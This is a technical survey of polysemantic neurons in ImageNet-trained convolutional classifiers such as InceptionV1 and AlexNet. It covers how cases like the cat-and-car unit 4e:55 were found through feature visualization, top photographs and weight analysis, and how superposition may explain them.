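# Polysemantic neurons in convolutional image classifiers: the documented cases, how they were verified, and how common they are

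## What a unit is, and when its responses count as unrelated

A polysemantic neuron is a unit in an artificial neural network that responds strongly to several kinds of input with nothing relevant in common. The best-known examples come from convolutional image classifiers, networks that take in a photograph and give a score to each category in a fixed list. Most of the classifiers in this literature learned from ImageNet, whose standard training set holds about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, from dog breeds to grocery stores. They include AlexNet (2012), InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet (2014), and the ResNet family (2015). Newer models overtook them on accuracy long ago, but researchers still study them, partly because they are small by current standards and partly because so many people have already described their individual units.

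Polysemantic units matter most to people who want to explain a network through its parts. If every unit stood for one thing, a strong connection from a wheel unit to a car unit would be easy to interpret. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), who argue for this approach in *Zoom In*, point out that when a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, there are effectively 25 connections, and nobody can consider them individually.

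### What a convolutional unit computes

A convolutional layer holds a set of filters. Each filter is a small array of weights, learned in training, that covers a window of, say, 3×3 positions and reaches through all the channels of the layer below. At each position the network multiplies the inputs in the window by the weights, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. A rectifier (ReLU) then replaces any negative result with zero. For unit $k$ at position $(x, y)$:

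$$a_k(x,y) = \max\Big(0,\; b_k + \sum_{c}\sum_{i,j} w_{k,c}(i,j)\, a_c(x+i,\,y+j)\Big)$$

Here $c$ runs over the channels of the layer below and $(i,j)$ over the window. The weights are the same at every position, so the filter produces a map of activations showing where in the image its pattern occurs and how strongly. A unit is one such channel, including both the filter and its map. In a fully connected layer, which has no spatial positions, a unit is a single neuron that outputs one number.

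Most papers say "neuron" for both. This is mostly harmless, but a channel has a separate activation at each position in its map, so a unit in a layer with a 14×14 map has 196 activations per image. A paper that reports a single activation for the unit has reduced these to one number, commonly by taking the largest or the average.

InceptionV1 and the ResNets are both more complicated than a plain stack of such layers. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes InceptionV1, in which most layers are modules. Each module applies 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters and a pooling branch to the same input in parallel, then concatenates their output channels. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet, in which each block adds its input to the output of its filters, channel by channel, and then applies the last ReLU.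 A unit at the end of a ResNet block therefore usually carries over the response of the same channel one block earlier, plus a correction.

### How the layers are named

Interpretability papers use the names mixed3a to mixed5b for the modules that Szegedy and colleagues called "inception (3a)" to "inception (5b)", and conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2 for the three ordinary convolutions before them. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) uses these layer names and sorts the 1,056 units of the first five layers into families. Gorton (2024) uses the same names in a later study of those layers with newer tools. A unit's number follows a colon, so 4e:55 is unit 55 of mixed4e.

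In ResNets, He and colleagues call the four main stages conv2_x to conv5_x. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet* names them layer1 to layer4, and most later work uses those names. Each stage contains several blocks (three, four, six and three in ResNet-50), and "layer4" alone normally means the output of the last block. The width also depends on the model, with layer4 having 512 units in ResNet-18 and 2,048 in ResNet-50.

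| Size of the activation map | InceptionV1 layers (units) | ResNet-50 stages (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 112×112 | conv2d0 (64) | conv1 (64) |
| 56×56 | conv2d1 (64), conv2d2 (192) | layer1 (256) |
| 28×28 | mixed3a (256), mixed3b (480) | layer2 (512) |
| 14×14 | mixed4a (512), 4b (512), 4c (512), 4d (528), 4e (832) | layer3 (1,024) |
| 7×7 | mixed5a (832), mixed5b (1,024) | layer4 (2,048) |

AlexNet and its close copies end in three fully connected layers, fc6, fc7 and fc8. Layers fc6 and fc7 have 4,096 units each. Layer fc8 has 1,000, one per ImageNet category, and these are the only units whose meaning the training labels fix in advance.

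### Two ways of looking at a unit

The older way to find out what a unit responds to is to collect its top images. Researchers run a large set of photographs through the network, sort them by the unit's activation, and look at the top ten or twenty. For a unit in an early or middle layer, they crop each photograph to the patch the unit receives. The examples are real photographs and can be very different from one another, and researchers can also look further down the list at images that activate the unit only moderately. But the images do not show what in them caused the response; a unit that detects grass and a unit that detects cows may have much the same top images. The list also depends on the dataset. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a study of language models, describes a neuron that fired on a wide variety of unrelated phrases in a sample of 300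 million tokens (words or pieces of words). In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples came from German words beginning with "Schönhe".

Feature visualization does without photographs. It starts from random noise, computes how a small change to each pixel would alter the unit's activation, changes the pixels accordingly, and repeats. As Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) write it in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, the aim is an image

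$$\mathbf{x}^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{x}} \big(\Phi_{l,j}(\mathbf{x}) - R_\theta(\mathbf{x})\big),$$

where $\Phi_{l,j}$ is the activation of unit $j$ in layer $l$ and $R_\theta$ is a penalty on images that look unnatural. Without some such constraint the result is mostly high-frequency noise that happens to excite the unit. With one, the pictures can be quite readable, and because the optimizer put everything in them there to raise the activation, they are evidence about causes. The drawback is that optimization tends to give one extreme image, which may show only one of the things the unit responds to. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, gets round this by optimizing several images together with a term that rewards them for differing; for unit 9 of mixed5a the result was several kinds of ball. The same term can also introduce irrelevant details, such as stray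 eyes. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* compares a unit's visualization to a variable name in a program, a handy label that need not cover everything the unit does.

### A unit with two causes

Take a unit with only two inputs, and numbers invented for the purpose. One input, $c$, is the activation of a cat-face detector in the layer below, and the other, $r$, that of a car-front detector. Both run from 0 (absent) to 1 (in plain view). The unit has a weight of 2 on each and a bias of −1:

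$$a = \max(0,\; 2c + 2r - 1)$$

The unit outputs 1 for a cat face alone, for a car front alone, and for a half-hidden cat next to a half-hidden car. It outputs 0 for an empty street, and also for a faint hint of a cat at $c = 0.3$, because the negative bias outweighs such weak evidence. Since three different scenes all give 1, later layers can distinguish them only by using the activations of other units.

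Small changes to the invented numbers matter a good deal. With a bias of −3, the unit would stay silent for either input alone and fire only for both together, so it would detect one thing, a cat with a car. If the bias is −1 again and the cat weight rises to 3, a cat face gives 2 and a car front still gives 1. When photographs are sorted by activation, cats then fill the top of the list and cars sit in a middle band, which anyone who looks only at the first twenty will miss. This is why some studies examine a unit over several activation ranges, such as the top 0.5% of responses and then a lower band.

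Real units have far more inputs than two. Those in mixed4e draw on the 528 channels of mixed4d.

### Polysemantic, multifaceted, pure

The usual definitions come from the glossary of *Zoom In*, which defines a feature as any scalar function of the input. In practice, a feature is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the units in a layer, and the simplest case is a single unit. A pure feature responds to only one latent variable, an underlying property that varies from image to image. A multifaceted feature responds to several different cases, and it is polysemantic if those cases are unrelated.

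Gurnee and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction but do not treat either term as a subtype of the other. They call a neuron faceted if the things that activate it share a meaning, as knives, forks and spoons do, and polysemantic if they do not, as with dice and poetry. They concede that the definition is subjective, because nobody has defined what counts as sharing a meaning. Under either set of terms, finding several visibly different clusters among a unit's top images does not by itself show that the unit's responses are unrelated.

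The grocery-store unit in the last layer of an AlexNet-type network responds to very different-looking images, yet no one would call it polysemantic. Nguyen and colleagues took the roughly 1,300 training photographs in that category, grouped them into ten clusters by how the network represents them, and synthesized an image from each cluster. The results included rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and the front of the shop seen from the car park. A heap of apples and a shop front look almost nothing alike, and the network classed some of the synthesized produce images as "custard apple" or "fig" first and "grocery store" second. The property these images share is their label, which people gave to all the training photographs and which training pushed the unit to match.

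Olah and colleagues describe a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right. No label settles in advance whether these two responses are related. The network processes the two poses in separate, mirrored pathways for several layers and then merges them, a pattern they call "unioning over cases". The merger is unremarkable because both poses are views of one kind of object, and turning a dog's head changes one view into the other. The unit is multifaceted, but arguably also pure, because it represents one variable, whether a dog's head is present.

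4e:55 also responds to several kinds of thing, namely cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues argue that it isn't detecting some subtle shape that cats and cars share, because the synthesized images show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork, each in its own right. The front of a car does have two round things where eyes would be, but if Olah and colleagues are right, the cases are connected only by the unit's response to them.

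### Who decides what is unrelated

Many cases between the dog head and the cat-and-car unit are disputed. Nguyen and colleagues found a unit in fc6 whose synthesized image seemed to blend a turtle with a scuba diver. Its top 15 images included turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks. They suggested "something underwater" as the best description, which covers all of these images with a single concept, but they thought of it after seeing the images. They also allowed that their clusters might be impure, or that the unit might be a true amalgam. Two further methods for tracing which parts of an image drive a unit did not settle the question.

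It is too easy to find a common property after seeing the images. People photograph both cat faces and car fronts head-on, for example. A property that explains a unit's responses should also predict its responses to new images. If the fc6 unit detects underwater scenes, a coral reef with no animals should excite it, and a turtle on a beach should not. A case in *Feature Visualization* comes close to passing this kind of test. Unit 143 of mixed4a looked at first like a detector of the tops of dogs' heads, but more varied synthesized images suggested that it responds to fur texture. This explains why the unit's top photographs included a spoon, which is unrelated to dogs as an object but resembled dog fur in colour and texture.

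A researcher's labels can also make a unit look purer than it is, or pure for the wrong concept. Gurnee and colleagues studied a neuron that separated the titles of scientific papers from other text almost perfectly by the usual score, although titles made up less than half of what activated it. The rest were section headings. The neuron's responses can hardly settle whether titles and section headings are one concept (headings of any sort) or two. As they note, whether a neuron counts as monosemantic, their word for pure, depends on what one accepts as a single feature.

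Counts of polysemantic units depend on these definitions. If a unit's top images must all show the same kind of object, four of the five image units just described (grocery store, cat and car, underwater, and fur) are polysemantic, and only the dog head unit is not. If the images only need to share some property that plausibly explains the response, just the cat and car unit, 4e:55, is polysemantic, with some doubt about the underwater unit.

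The favoured explanation for units like 4e:55 is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units, so each unit can help represent several features. Superposition is a claim about a whole layer, and finding a polysemantic unit does not establish it. A layer with no more features than units could still have polysemantic units if the directions that represent its features did not line up with individual units.

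## Cases found by inspecting synthetic images and top photographs

Researchers found the first polysemantic neurons by looking at photographs that activated a neuron and images optimized to activate it. They also used one webcam view, which showed a cat and a flowered blanket.

### Faces and flowers in a copy of AlexNet

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that plots every unit's activation map live as a webcam runs. The network is nearly identical to AlexNet, and its last convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 units, each with a 13×13 map. Someone in front of the camera can turn, step back or hold up an object and watch the map change, so it takes seconds to try out a guess about a unit.

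The nine training images that most excite unit 151 of conv5 all show human faces. On camera, the unit also responded to a cat's face, and it responded to lions' faces in a photograph. The top nine images alone would therefore have suggested too narrow a description of the unit. Its response changed little with scale, pose or lighting. The network learned to detect faces without a label for them, since ImageNet has no face category but many of its photographs contain faces. The unit is multifaceted but hardly polysemantic, because everything it responded to was a face.

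Unit 2 of conv5 is a better candidate. Its top nine images suggest a detector of dog faces, yet in the webcam view it also responded to the flowers on the blanket. The synthetic images for the unit partly show this second response. To make such images, Yosinski and colleagues alternated a step up the gradient of the unit's activation $a_i$ with a correction towards something more natural-looking:

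$$\mathbf{x}_{t+1} = r_\theta\big(\mathbf{x}_t + \eta\,\nabla a_i(\mathbf{x}_t)\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\eta$ is the step size, and the operator $r_\theta$ can shrink all pixel values, blur the image, and set to zero any pixels that are faint or contribute little to the activation. They tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four. They also ran the ascent from several random starting images, because differences among the results give some idea of how an image can vary and still activate the unit.

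Yosinski and colleagues point out that an analysis of the top nine images alone would have missed the flowers. But their evidence for the flower response is thin. They describe one scene in a figure caption and do not compare how strongly flowers and dogs drive the unit. A dog's dark nose in pale fur also looks somewhat like the dark centre of a flower, and they did not test other objects with that pattern.

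They did not present unit 2 as a problem. They were surprised that so many units in conv4 and conv5 had an obvious subject, such as text, fruit or faces. But they also remarked that some units match no natural part of an object, and that the network might therefore divide up the world differently from people.

### Sorting the photographs before optimizing

Running the optimizer from several random images is a weak way to look for a unit's other responses. Erhan and colleagues had found in 2009 that different random starts usually led to the same picture. Nguyen and colleagues therefore began each run from a different kind of photograph. For a hidden unit in their AlexNet-type network the procedure goes as follows:

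1. Run the 50,000 ImageNet validation images through the network and keep the 1,000 (the top 2%) that activate the unit most. For a unit that receives only part of the image, keep the patch it receives.
2. Describe each image by the activations of the unit's whole layer. In fc6 that gives 4,096 numbers. In conv3 it gives 384, one per channel at a single position.
3. Compress these descriptions to 50 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variation. Then lay them out on a plane with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar items close together.
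4. Divide the plane into ten clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of ten centres and moves the centres until they settle.
5. Average the 15 images nearest to each cluster's centre, pixel by pixel, into one blurry picture.
6. Start the optimizer from each of the ten blurry pictures.

The researcher chooses the number of clusters in advance, so getting ten results does not mean the neuron has ten meanings. Nguyen and colleagues call finding the true number of facets an open question. They chose to average 15 images at a time after trying 1, 50, 100 and 200. Taking a smaller share of top images, between 0.05% and 0.3%, did not make the pictures look better.

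The pictures for a given unit hardly differed in conv1 and conv2. From conv3 upwards, they differed first in rotation, pose and colour, then in the number and kind of objects in higher layers. Nguyen and colleagues picked the examples by hand, so they indicate what a layer can contain but may not be typical.

Nguyen and colleagues described the turtle-and-diver unit, number 22 of fc6, as detecting "something underwater." That reading rests on its top 15 images. The clusters drawn from its top 1,000 images fit the reading less well, since they also contain bells, human faces and trucks. When Nguyen and colleagues started the optimizer from an average of human faces or of cars, it still produced nearly the same picture, something like a turtle wearing goggles.

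Nguyen and colleagues then tried two methods that trace an activation back to the pixels responsible for it. Deconvolution gave images too noisy to interpret. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the activation among the inputs layer by layer back to the pixels, highlighted the outlines of divers, sharks and turtles, but also those of a metal bell, human heads and car wheels. This added a third possibility to the true amalgam and the underwater concept, which was that the unit responds to a rounded outline vaguely resembling goggles. They could not decide between the three, and also thought the unit might be one part of a code spread over many units, in which case it need not have a meaning of its own.

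The bells and trucks are weaker evidence of an amalgam than they look. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photographs per category, so even a perfect detector of one category would have photographs from at least 20 categories in its top 1,000. The "ostrich" unit in fc8, shown in the supplement to the 2016 paper, is in effect a control. It was trained to detect ostriches, yet it also has clusters of leopards and lizards. The photographs shown for each cluster were picked at random, so they don't indicate how strongly trucks activate unit 22 compared with turtles.

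For units in the convolutional layers, the optimizer usually stayed close to the kind of photograph it started from. For many units in fc6 and fc7, it produced the same picture from every starting photograph. For unit 461 of fc6, the result was a yellow dog combined with a bathtub, whether the optimizer started from photocopiers or trucks. The pictures for two fc7 units each had a single subject, an arch for unit 159 and a quail-like bird for unit 466.

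We would expect a unit with two independent causes to produce a mixed picture like the dog and bathtub. In the earlier invented unit, with activation $\max(0,\,2c+2r-1)$, a cat face or a car front alone at full strength gives 1, and both together give 3, so an optimizer that can draw both should do so. But a unit that detects some unfamiliar shape common to dogs and bathtubs could produce the same picture, so convergence doesn't distinguish between these explanations either.

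### Making the synthetic images differ

*Feature Visualization* applied a simpler method to InceptionV1 in 2017, one that needs no photographs as starting points. It begins with the choice of what to maximize. One can optimize a unit's activation at a single position of its map or over the whole map, and most of the pictures in the article use the whole map. Writing $a_z(x,y;I)$ for the activation of unit $z$ at position $(x,y)$ when the network sees image $I$, the objective is

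$$C_{\text{unit}}(I) = \sum_{x,y} a_z(x,y;I).$$

Each picture took 2,560 steps. At every step, before computing the gradient, the program padded the image, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again. These changes remove fine noise that excites the unit only in one exact position but leave recognizable shapes.

Plain optimization usually shows a single facet of what a unit responds to, because gradient ascent climbs to one maximum near its starting point and nothing in this objective rewards covering the other facets. Some maxima are also easier to reach than others. When Nguyen and colleagues started from stuffed or cut-open peppers to visualize the "bell pepper" unit, they got whole peppers. One explanation they offered is that more starting points lead to whole peppers because whole peppers are much more common in the training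 photographs.

To penalize images for resembling one another, *Feature Visualization* computes for each a Gram matrix, a table of which channels in a layer are active together:

$$G_{i,j} = \sum_{x,y} a_i(x,y)\,a_j(x,y)$$

Because the sum runs over all positions, the table records what is in the image but not where it is. Moving a cat from left to right leaves it essentially unchanged, so the optimizer cannot satisfy the penalty just by rearranging things. The diversity term then adds up the cosine similarities between the tables of every pair of images, with a minus sign:

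$$C_{\text{diversity}} = -\sum_a \sum_{b\neq a} \frac{\operatorname{vec}(G_a)\cdot\operatorname{vec}(G_b)}{\lVert\operatorname{vec}(G_a)\rVert\,\lVert\operatorname{vec}(G_b)\rVert}$$

Here $\operatorname{vec}$ turns a table into one long list of numbers. The optimizer maximizes the activations of all the images plus a weight times this term.

Suppose the layer used for the comparison has only two channels, one for cat faces and one for car fronts. An image of a cat face has a Gram matrix with a 1 in the cat-cat cell and zeros elsewhere, and an image of a car front has its 1 in the car-car cell. Two cat images have a cosine similarity of 1, and because the sum counts each pair twice, the diversity term is −2. A cat image and a car image have a similarity of 0, so the term is 0. If the unit responds equally to both subjects, both pairs activate it equally, and the diversity term gives the cat-and-car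 pair the higher total score.

The toy case also suggests why the method produces artifacts. With three images and two subjects, at least two images must show the same subject, and the optimizer can reduce the penalty by adding something irrelevant to one of them. This presumably explains the stray eyes in some of the published pictures.

For unit 97 of mixed4a, the method produced four variations on curved shapes. *Feature Visualization* notes that the images for the ball unit in mixed5a do not cleanly separate soccer balls from golf or tennis balls. Clustering real photographs separates such cases more naturally, but according to the article, it may be less useful for predicting how the network behaves on different data.

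Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* that the supplement to the 2016 paper and *Feature Visualization* were perhaps the first to explicitly identify units with several unrelated features in convolutional image classifiers. The flower example from Yosinski and colleagues (2015) is earlier, but they did not conclude from it that units could have several unrelated features.

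### The cat-and-car unit

For unit 4e:55, *Feature Visualization* (2017) shows an image made by plain optimization, a set made with the diversity term, and a selection of top photographs. According to the text, the unit responds to two types of animal faces and to car bodies; the caption lists cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues (2020) list cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. They refer readers to the 2017 article for a fuller discussion, but it covers the unit in only a few sentences.

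The two descriptions differ slightly. The later one omits foxes and adds cat legs, without an explanation. Fox and cat faces are similar enough that they might well have been merged on a second look, and the legs may have been visible all along. One could reasonably count two meanings for the unit (cat-like animals and cars), three, or four (cat faces, fox faces, cat legs and cars). Both descriptions include animals and cars, and the unit is polysemantic because it responds to both.

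The synthetic pictures contain whiskers, fur and shiny bodywork, which would not be needed to excite the unit if it responded to a shape common to cats and cars. This is good evidence against a shared feature, though slightly weaker for pictures made with the diversity term, which may introduce a detail only to make one picture differ from the others. The top photographs, which the diversity term does not affect, show that real cats and real cars both excite the unit. The synthetic pictures make it unlikely that the cause is something incidental in those photographs, such as the road under the car.

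Neither article reports a direct test of a proposed shared property. Olah and colleagues do set out a list of seven tests, and it would be easy to assume that 4e:55 went through them, but they give the results for curve detectors in mixed3b:

- Synthetic images made to excite the units consist of curves.
- The top photographs contain curves at the expected angle.
- Artificially drawn curves excite the units, while straight lines and sharp corners do not excite them strongly.
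- If one rotates a photograph, one unit falls silent as the unit for the next angle starts to respond.
- The incoming weights spell out a way of detecting curves.
- Later units that use the curve detectors respond to things that have curves, such as circles and spirals.
- Weights set by hand on this understanding largely reproduce the units' behaviour.

For 4e:55, the published evidence covers the first two items on the list. Olah and colleagues consider that combination quite a strong argument for their dog-head unit, and suggest going further by rendering a 3D model of a dog head from many angles. The equivalent for 4e:55 would be to render cars without headlights, or cats without whiskers, and measure the response. They also describe a car detector in mixed4c whose signal the next layer spreads over dog units. This is evidence that the network mixes cars with animals more widely, but it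 comes from the weights and concerns units other than 4e:55.

AISafety.info's later introductory page, *what are polysemantic neurons*, makes a more confident claim. It considers whether a unit that responds to cats and cars might detect something like "sleekness", in which case images generated to excite it should also include snakes and ferrets. It says researchers have run experiments like this on similar units and found that they respond only to cats and cars. The page gives no source for these experiments, and the articles of 2017 and 2020 report no such test.

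The claim may be a loose description of the diversity method, which generates a range of images for a unit, but if so, it omits the foxes. Even if the claim is accurate, the absence of snakes from a few synthetic images would be weaker evidence than finding that photographs of snakes don't activate the unit.

### Other cases in InceptionV1, layer by layer

The appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows pictures for every unit from mixed3a to mixed5b, with a short comment on each layer. The comments on 3a and 3b mention only textures. The pictures begin to show parts of objects in 4a, and whole subjects such as billiard balls, trees, wheels and dogs on leashes in 4b and 4c. According to the comment on 4d, that layer has specific detectors for dog snouts and snake heads, but units that respond to several unrelated concepts also start to appear there. *Feature Visualization* recommends checking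 such units against both diverse synthetic images and photographs.

According to the appendix, many units in 4e either distinguish particular animal species or respond to several concepts, which are usually still visually similar. The table lists the appendix's examples, along with one from 4a whose caption names two subjects. The appendix says only that the ice cream unit responds to texture and that combinations such as dishes and sombreros look alike. The specific properties in the third column and the tests in the fourth are conjectures.

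| Layer | Stimuli | Possible shared property | Photograph that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed4a | text; rivets | small, regularly spaced marks with strong contrast | perforated metal |
| mixed4e | turtle shells; fretted instruments | a grid of lines on a smooth brown surface | a tiled floor in the same colours |
| mixed4e | satellite dishes; sombreros | a wide, round rim around a raised centre | a hubcap |
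| mixed4e | ice cream; bread; cauliflower | a pale, lumpy texture | rough plaster |

If the conjectures are right, none of these units is polysemantic in the strict sense. The sombrero unit would detect one shape, and its two names would seem unrelated only because people sort objects by use. 4e:55 is different because nobody looking at its pictures has found a similar single description for them. The conjecture about fretted instruments is the least certain of the four. The appendix calls the response to turtle shells predictable and the response to instruments interesting, and a grid is only one of several things the shells and instruments might have in common.

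According to the appendix, the pictures for layer 5a are harder to read, but the concepts are often still quite specific, such as candles, brass instruments and traffic lights. In 5b, the last layer before the classifier's output, the pictures are mostly nonsensical collages, and the units no longer seem to correspond to particularly meaningful ideas.

However, a synthetic image may look like a collage partly because of the method used to make it. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) argue that optimizing for maximum activation produces repeated fragments and irrelevant content. For instance, a unit that detects part of an animal's face may also respond slightly to grass, because animals and grass appear together in the training photographs. Their method instead collects the patches that most excite a unit and records how strongly the channels in earlier layers respond to them,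 giving more weight to channels that LRP marks as relevant to the unit. It then adjusts the synthetic image until it produces a similar distribution of activations in those channels. People in a user study found the resulting images easier to understand.

Whether this method would help with a polysemantic unit depends on its reference patches. It averages over them, so an unsorted mixture of cats and cars would presumably produce a target that matches neither cats nor cars. Görgün and colleagues also tried drawing the reference patches from clusters, which resembles the 2016 sorting step.

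Later work has revised the remark about 4d more clearly. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few of many learned directions. Some of these directions split polysemantic units into purer parts, so such units exist well before 4d, in layers where the appendix mentions only textures. Browsing could easily have missed them because two unrelated textures are much harder to tell apart at a glance than a cat and a car.

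*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) applied a similar tool to mixed4a through mixed4e and found directions for animals in particular poses, body parts and individual types of dog in each layer. This is compatible with the 2017 comments, which describe single units, because a layer can represent a specific concept along some direction even if an individual unit responds to a mixture.

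Black and colleagues added unit 233 of layer 5a, which seems to respond to dog noses, metal poles and perhaps boats. They found it in the PyTorch version of InceptionV1, which uses batch normalization, a rescaling of each channel's activations that the original network lacked. The two versions have different weights, so unit 233 of mixed5a in the 2017 appendix is a different unit.

### From single cases to a count

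Inspecting images is a good way to show that a polysemantic unit exists. A reader can look at the pictures for 4e:55, see cats and cars, and try to think of a better description. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) says feature visualization provided the first compelling evidence of polysemanticity, and calls that evidence qualitative.

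These cases don't show how common polysemantic neurons are. The layers shown in the 2017 appendix contain 5,488 units, and the captions in its overview name the subjects of 24, four for each layer from 4a to 5a. Three of the four in 4e respond to more than one kind of object, but the examples were chosen for their interest, so they don't show that three quarters of that layer's 832 units do the same. The appendix also says that "many" units in 4e distinguish species or react to several concepts, but this combines two different groups. The 2016 units were hand-picked too, so they can't be used to estimate a frequency either.

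Looking through every unit would not be enough, because a unit's top images can omit something it responds to, as they did with the flowers. Suppose 5% of the photographs that strongly excite a unit show cars, and these are scattered at random through the ranking. The chance that the top nine include no cars is then $0.95^9$, or about 63%. If 20% show cars, the chance falls to about 13%. If cars excite the unit less than cats do, they rank lower and both chances rise.

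A longer list catches more of these responses but also includes more images that excite the unit only weakly. *DUNE* (2026), a method for separating the concepts in a polysemantic unit, still starts from the strongest activations and leaves the length of the list as a setting. It ranks positions in the activation map, so one photograph can appear several times, once for each region that excites the unit. *DUNE* notes that a longer list covers a broader range of activation strengths and may capture more concepts. The number of units that look polysemantic can therefore change with the length of the list, even within the same network.

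## Evidence from the weights between layers

Images can show that cats and cars both excite a unit, whereas the weights show how the network computes that response. If 4e:55 detected some shape that cats and cars share, its strongest inputs should detect that shape. If it instead responds to cats and cars separately, some of its strong inputs should detect parts of cats and others parts of cars.

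### How to read a unit's inputs

*Visualizing Weights*, an article on methods for this kind of work, points out that beyond the first layer a filter reads too many channels for its weights to be easy to display directly. A 5×5 filter in mixed4d reads the 512 channels of mixed4c, which makes 12,800 weights. The article's quick remedy is to compress the channels to three with non-negative matrix factorization and show them as red, green and blue. This gives a picture of where in the window the inputs matter, but three colours could easily lump cat and car inputs together. To find a second cause, one has to take the inputs separately:

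1. For each channel $c$ in the layer below, compute the overall size of its weights into unit $k$, $s_{k,c} = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} w_{k,c}(i,j)^2}$, and rank the channels by it.
2. Work out what the highest-ranked channels detect, from their own synthetic images and top photographs.
3. Look at where in the window each channel's weights are positive, so that the pattern excites the unit, and where they are negative, so that it inhibits the unit.
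4. Do the same for the next layer, to see which later units use the output and for what.

InceptionV1 complicates the first step. Many of its filters sit behind a 1×1 convolution that squeezes the channels into a smaller number, the bottleneck. Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights together:

$$w_{k,c}(i,j) = \sum_b v_{k,b}(i,j)\,u_{b,c}$$

Here $u_{b,c}$ is the weight from channel $c$ to bottleneck channel $b$, and $v_{k,b}(i,j)$ is the weight from bottleneck channel $b$ to unit $k$. They note that this ignores the ReLU in between, which can matter. For example, if both weights are −1, their product is +1, so a car detector in channel $c$ appears to excite unit $k$. But a car alone pushes the bottleneck channel below zero, so the ReLU sets it to zero and nothing reaches unit $k$.

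A list of strong inputs also doesn't show whether any one of them is enough to activate the unit. In the invented cat-and-car unit, that depended on the bias. The positions of the inputs can help show how they are related. If wheels excite a unit at the bottom of its receptive field and windows excite it at the top, the two inputs probably belong to one object.

The dog-head unit shows what related causes look like in the weights. The mirrored pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads inhibit each other at each step. Units that detect a head with a neck respond to the head only on the correct side. Where the pathways merge, the regions of excitation extend from the centre in opposite directions, so that the snouts converge on the same point. There is no reason to expect this symmetry in a unit that responds to both cats and cars. Olah and colleagues also used weights to look for a second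 cause in their curve detectors and saw no sign of one, although there were many small weights that they could not explain.

### A car detector that feeds dog units

The best-known case from the weights involves unit 447 in mixed4c, which Olah and colleagues identified as a pure car detector. It detects car windows at the top of its input area and wheels at the bottom. Its signal goes to several units in the next layer, mixed4d, that seem mainly to detect something else, in particular dogs. Olah and colleagues had expected to find another pure car detector there. Their diagram shows three of the units that receive the car signal, 241, 277 and 417.

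Olah and colleagues concluded that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate". The network already had a unit for cars alone, and the next layer mixed its signal with others, so difficulty in detecting cars separately from dogs does not seem to explain the mixed units. Training adjusts weights to reduce errors and has no intentions, so "deliberate" has to mean that the mixture helped the network classify images, or at least left more units free for other uses.

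They call the mixing superposition and suggest that it conserves neurons for more important tasks. It works on one condition, that cars and dogs don't occur together, since a later layer can then still recover the dog signal accurately. A small example, again with invented numbers, shows how. Two units each detect a kind of dog, with signals $d_A$ and $d_B$, and both also receive the car signal $r$:

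$$a_1 = d_A + r, \qquad a_2 = d_B + r$$

The next layer can recover all three signals with three units, $\max(0,\,a_1+a_2-1)$ for cars, $\max(0,\,a_1-a_2)$ for dog A and $\max(0,\,a_2-a_1)$ for dog B.

| Scene | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | Car unit | Dog A unit | Dog B unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| dog B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| car and dog A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
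| dogs A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The answers are exact when an image contains only one subject. When it contains a car and a dog, the car signal is twice as strong as it should be. When it contains both dogs, the result is a car and no dogs. So cars must rarely appear with dogs, and the dogs that share the car signal must also rarely appear with each other. *Zoom In* gives no figures for how often any of these combinations occur in ImageNet.

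In a wide layer the errors can be much smaller, because each signal can be spread over many units. Olah and colleagues point out that a layer of $n$ units can have only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) later studied when it helps a network to share neurons between features. It trained small networks on artificial features and found that neurons went from monosemantic to polysemantic as the features became rarer. In one series of networks with five neurons, when each feature was present 5% to 8% of the time, the network represented eight features and every neuron was polysemantic. At 4% or less, it represented ten features, one for each possible pair of neurons.

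Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat sharing as a matter of how a network divides limited capacity among its features. A common measure of the capacity that feature $i$ receives, with direction $w_i$, is

$$C_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^4}{\sum_j \langle w_i, w_j\rangle^2},$$

which is 1 if the feature overlaps with no other and less if it does. In the car-and-dogs example, the directions are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. Each dog gets a capacity of ½ and the car gets ⅔, so no feature has a full dimension to itself.

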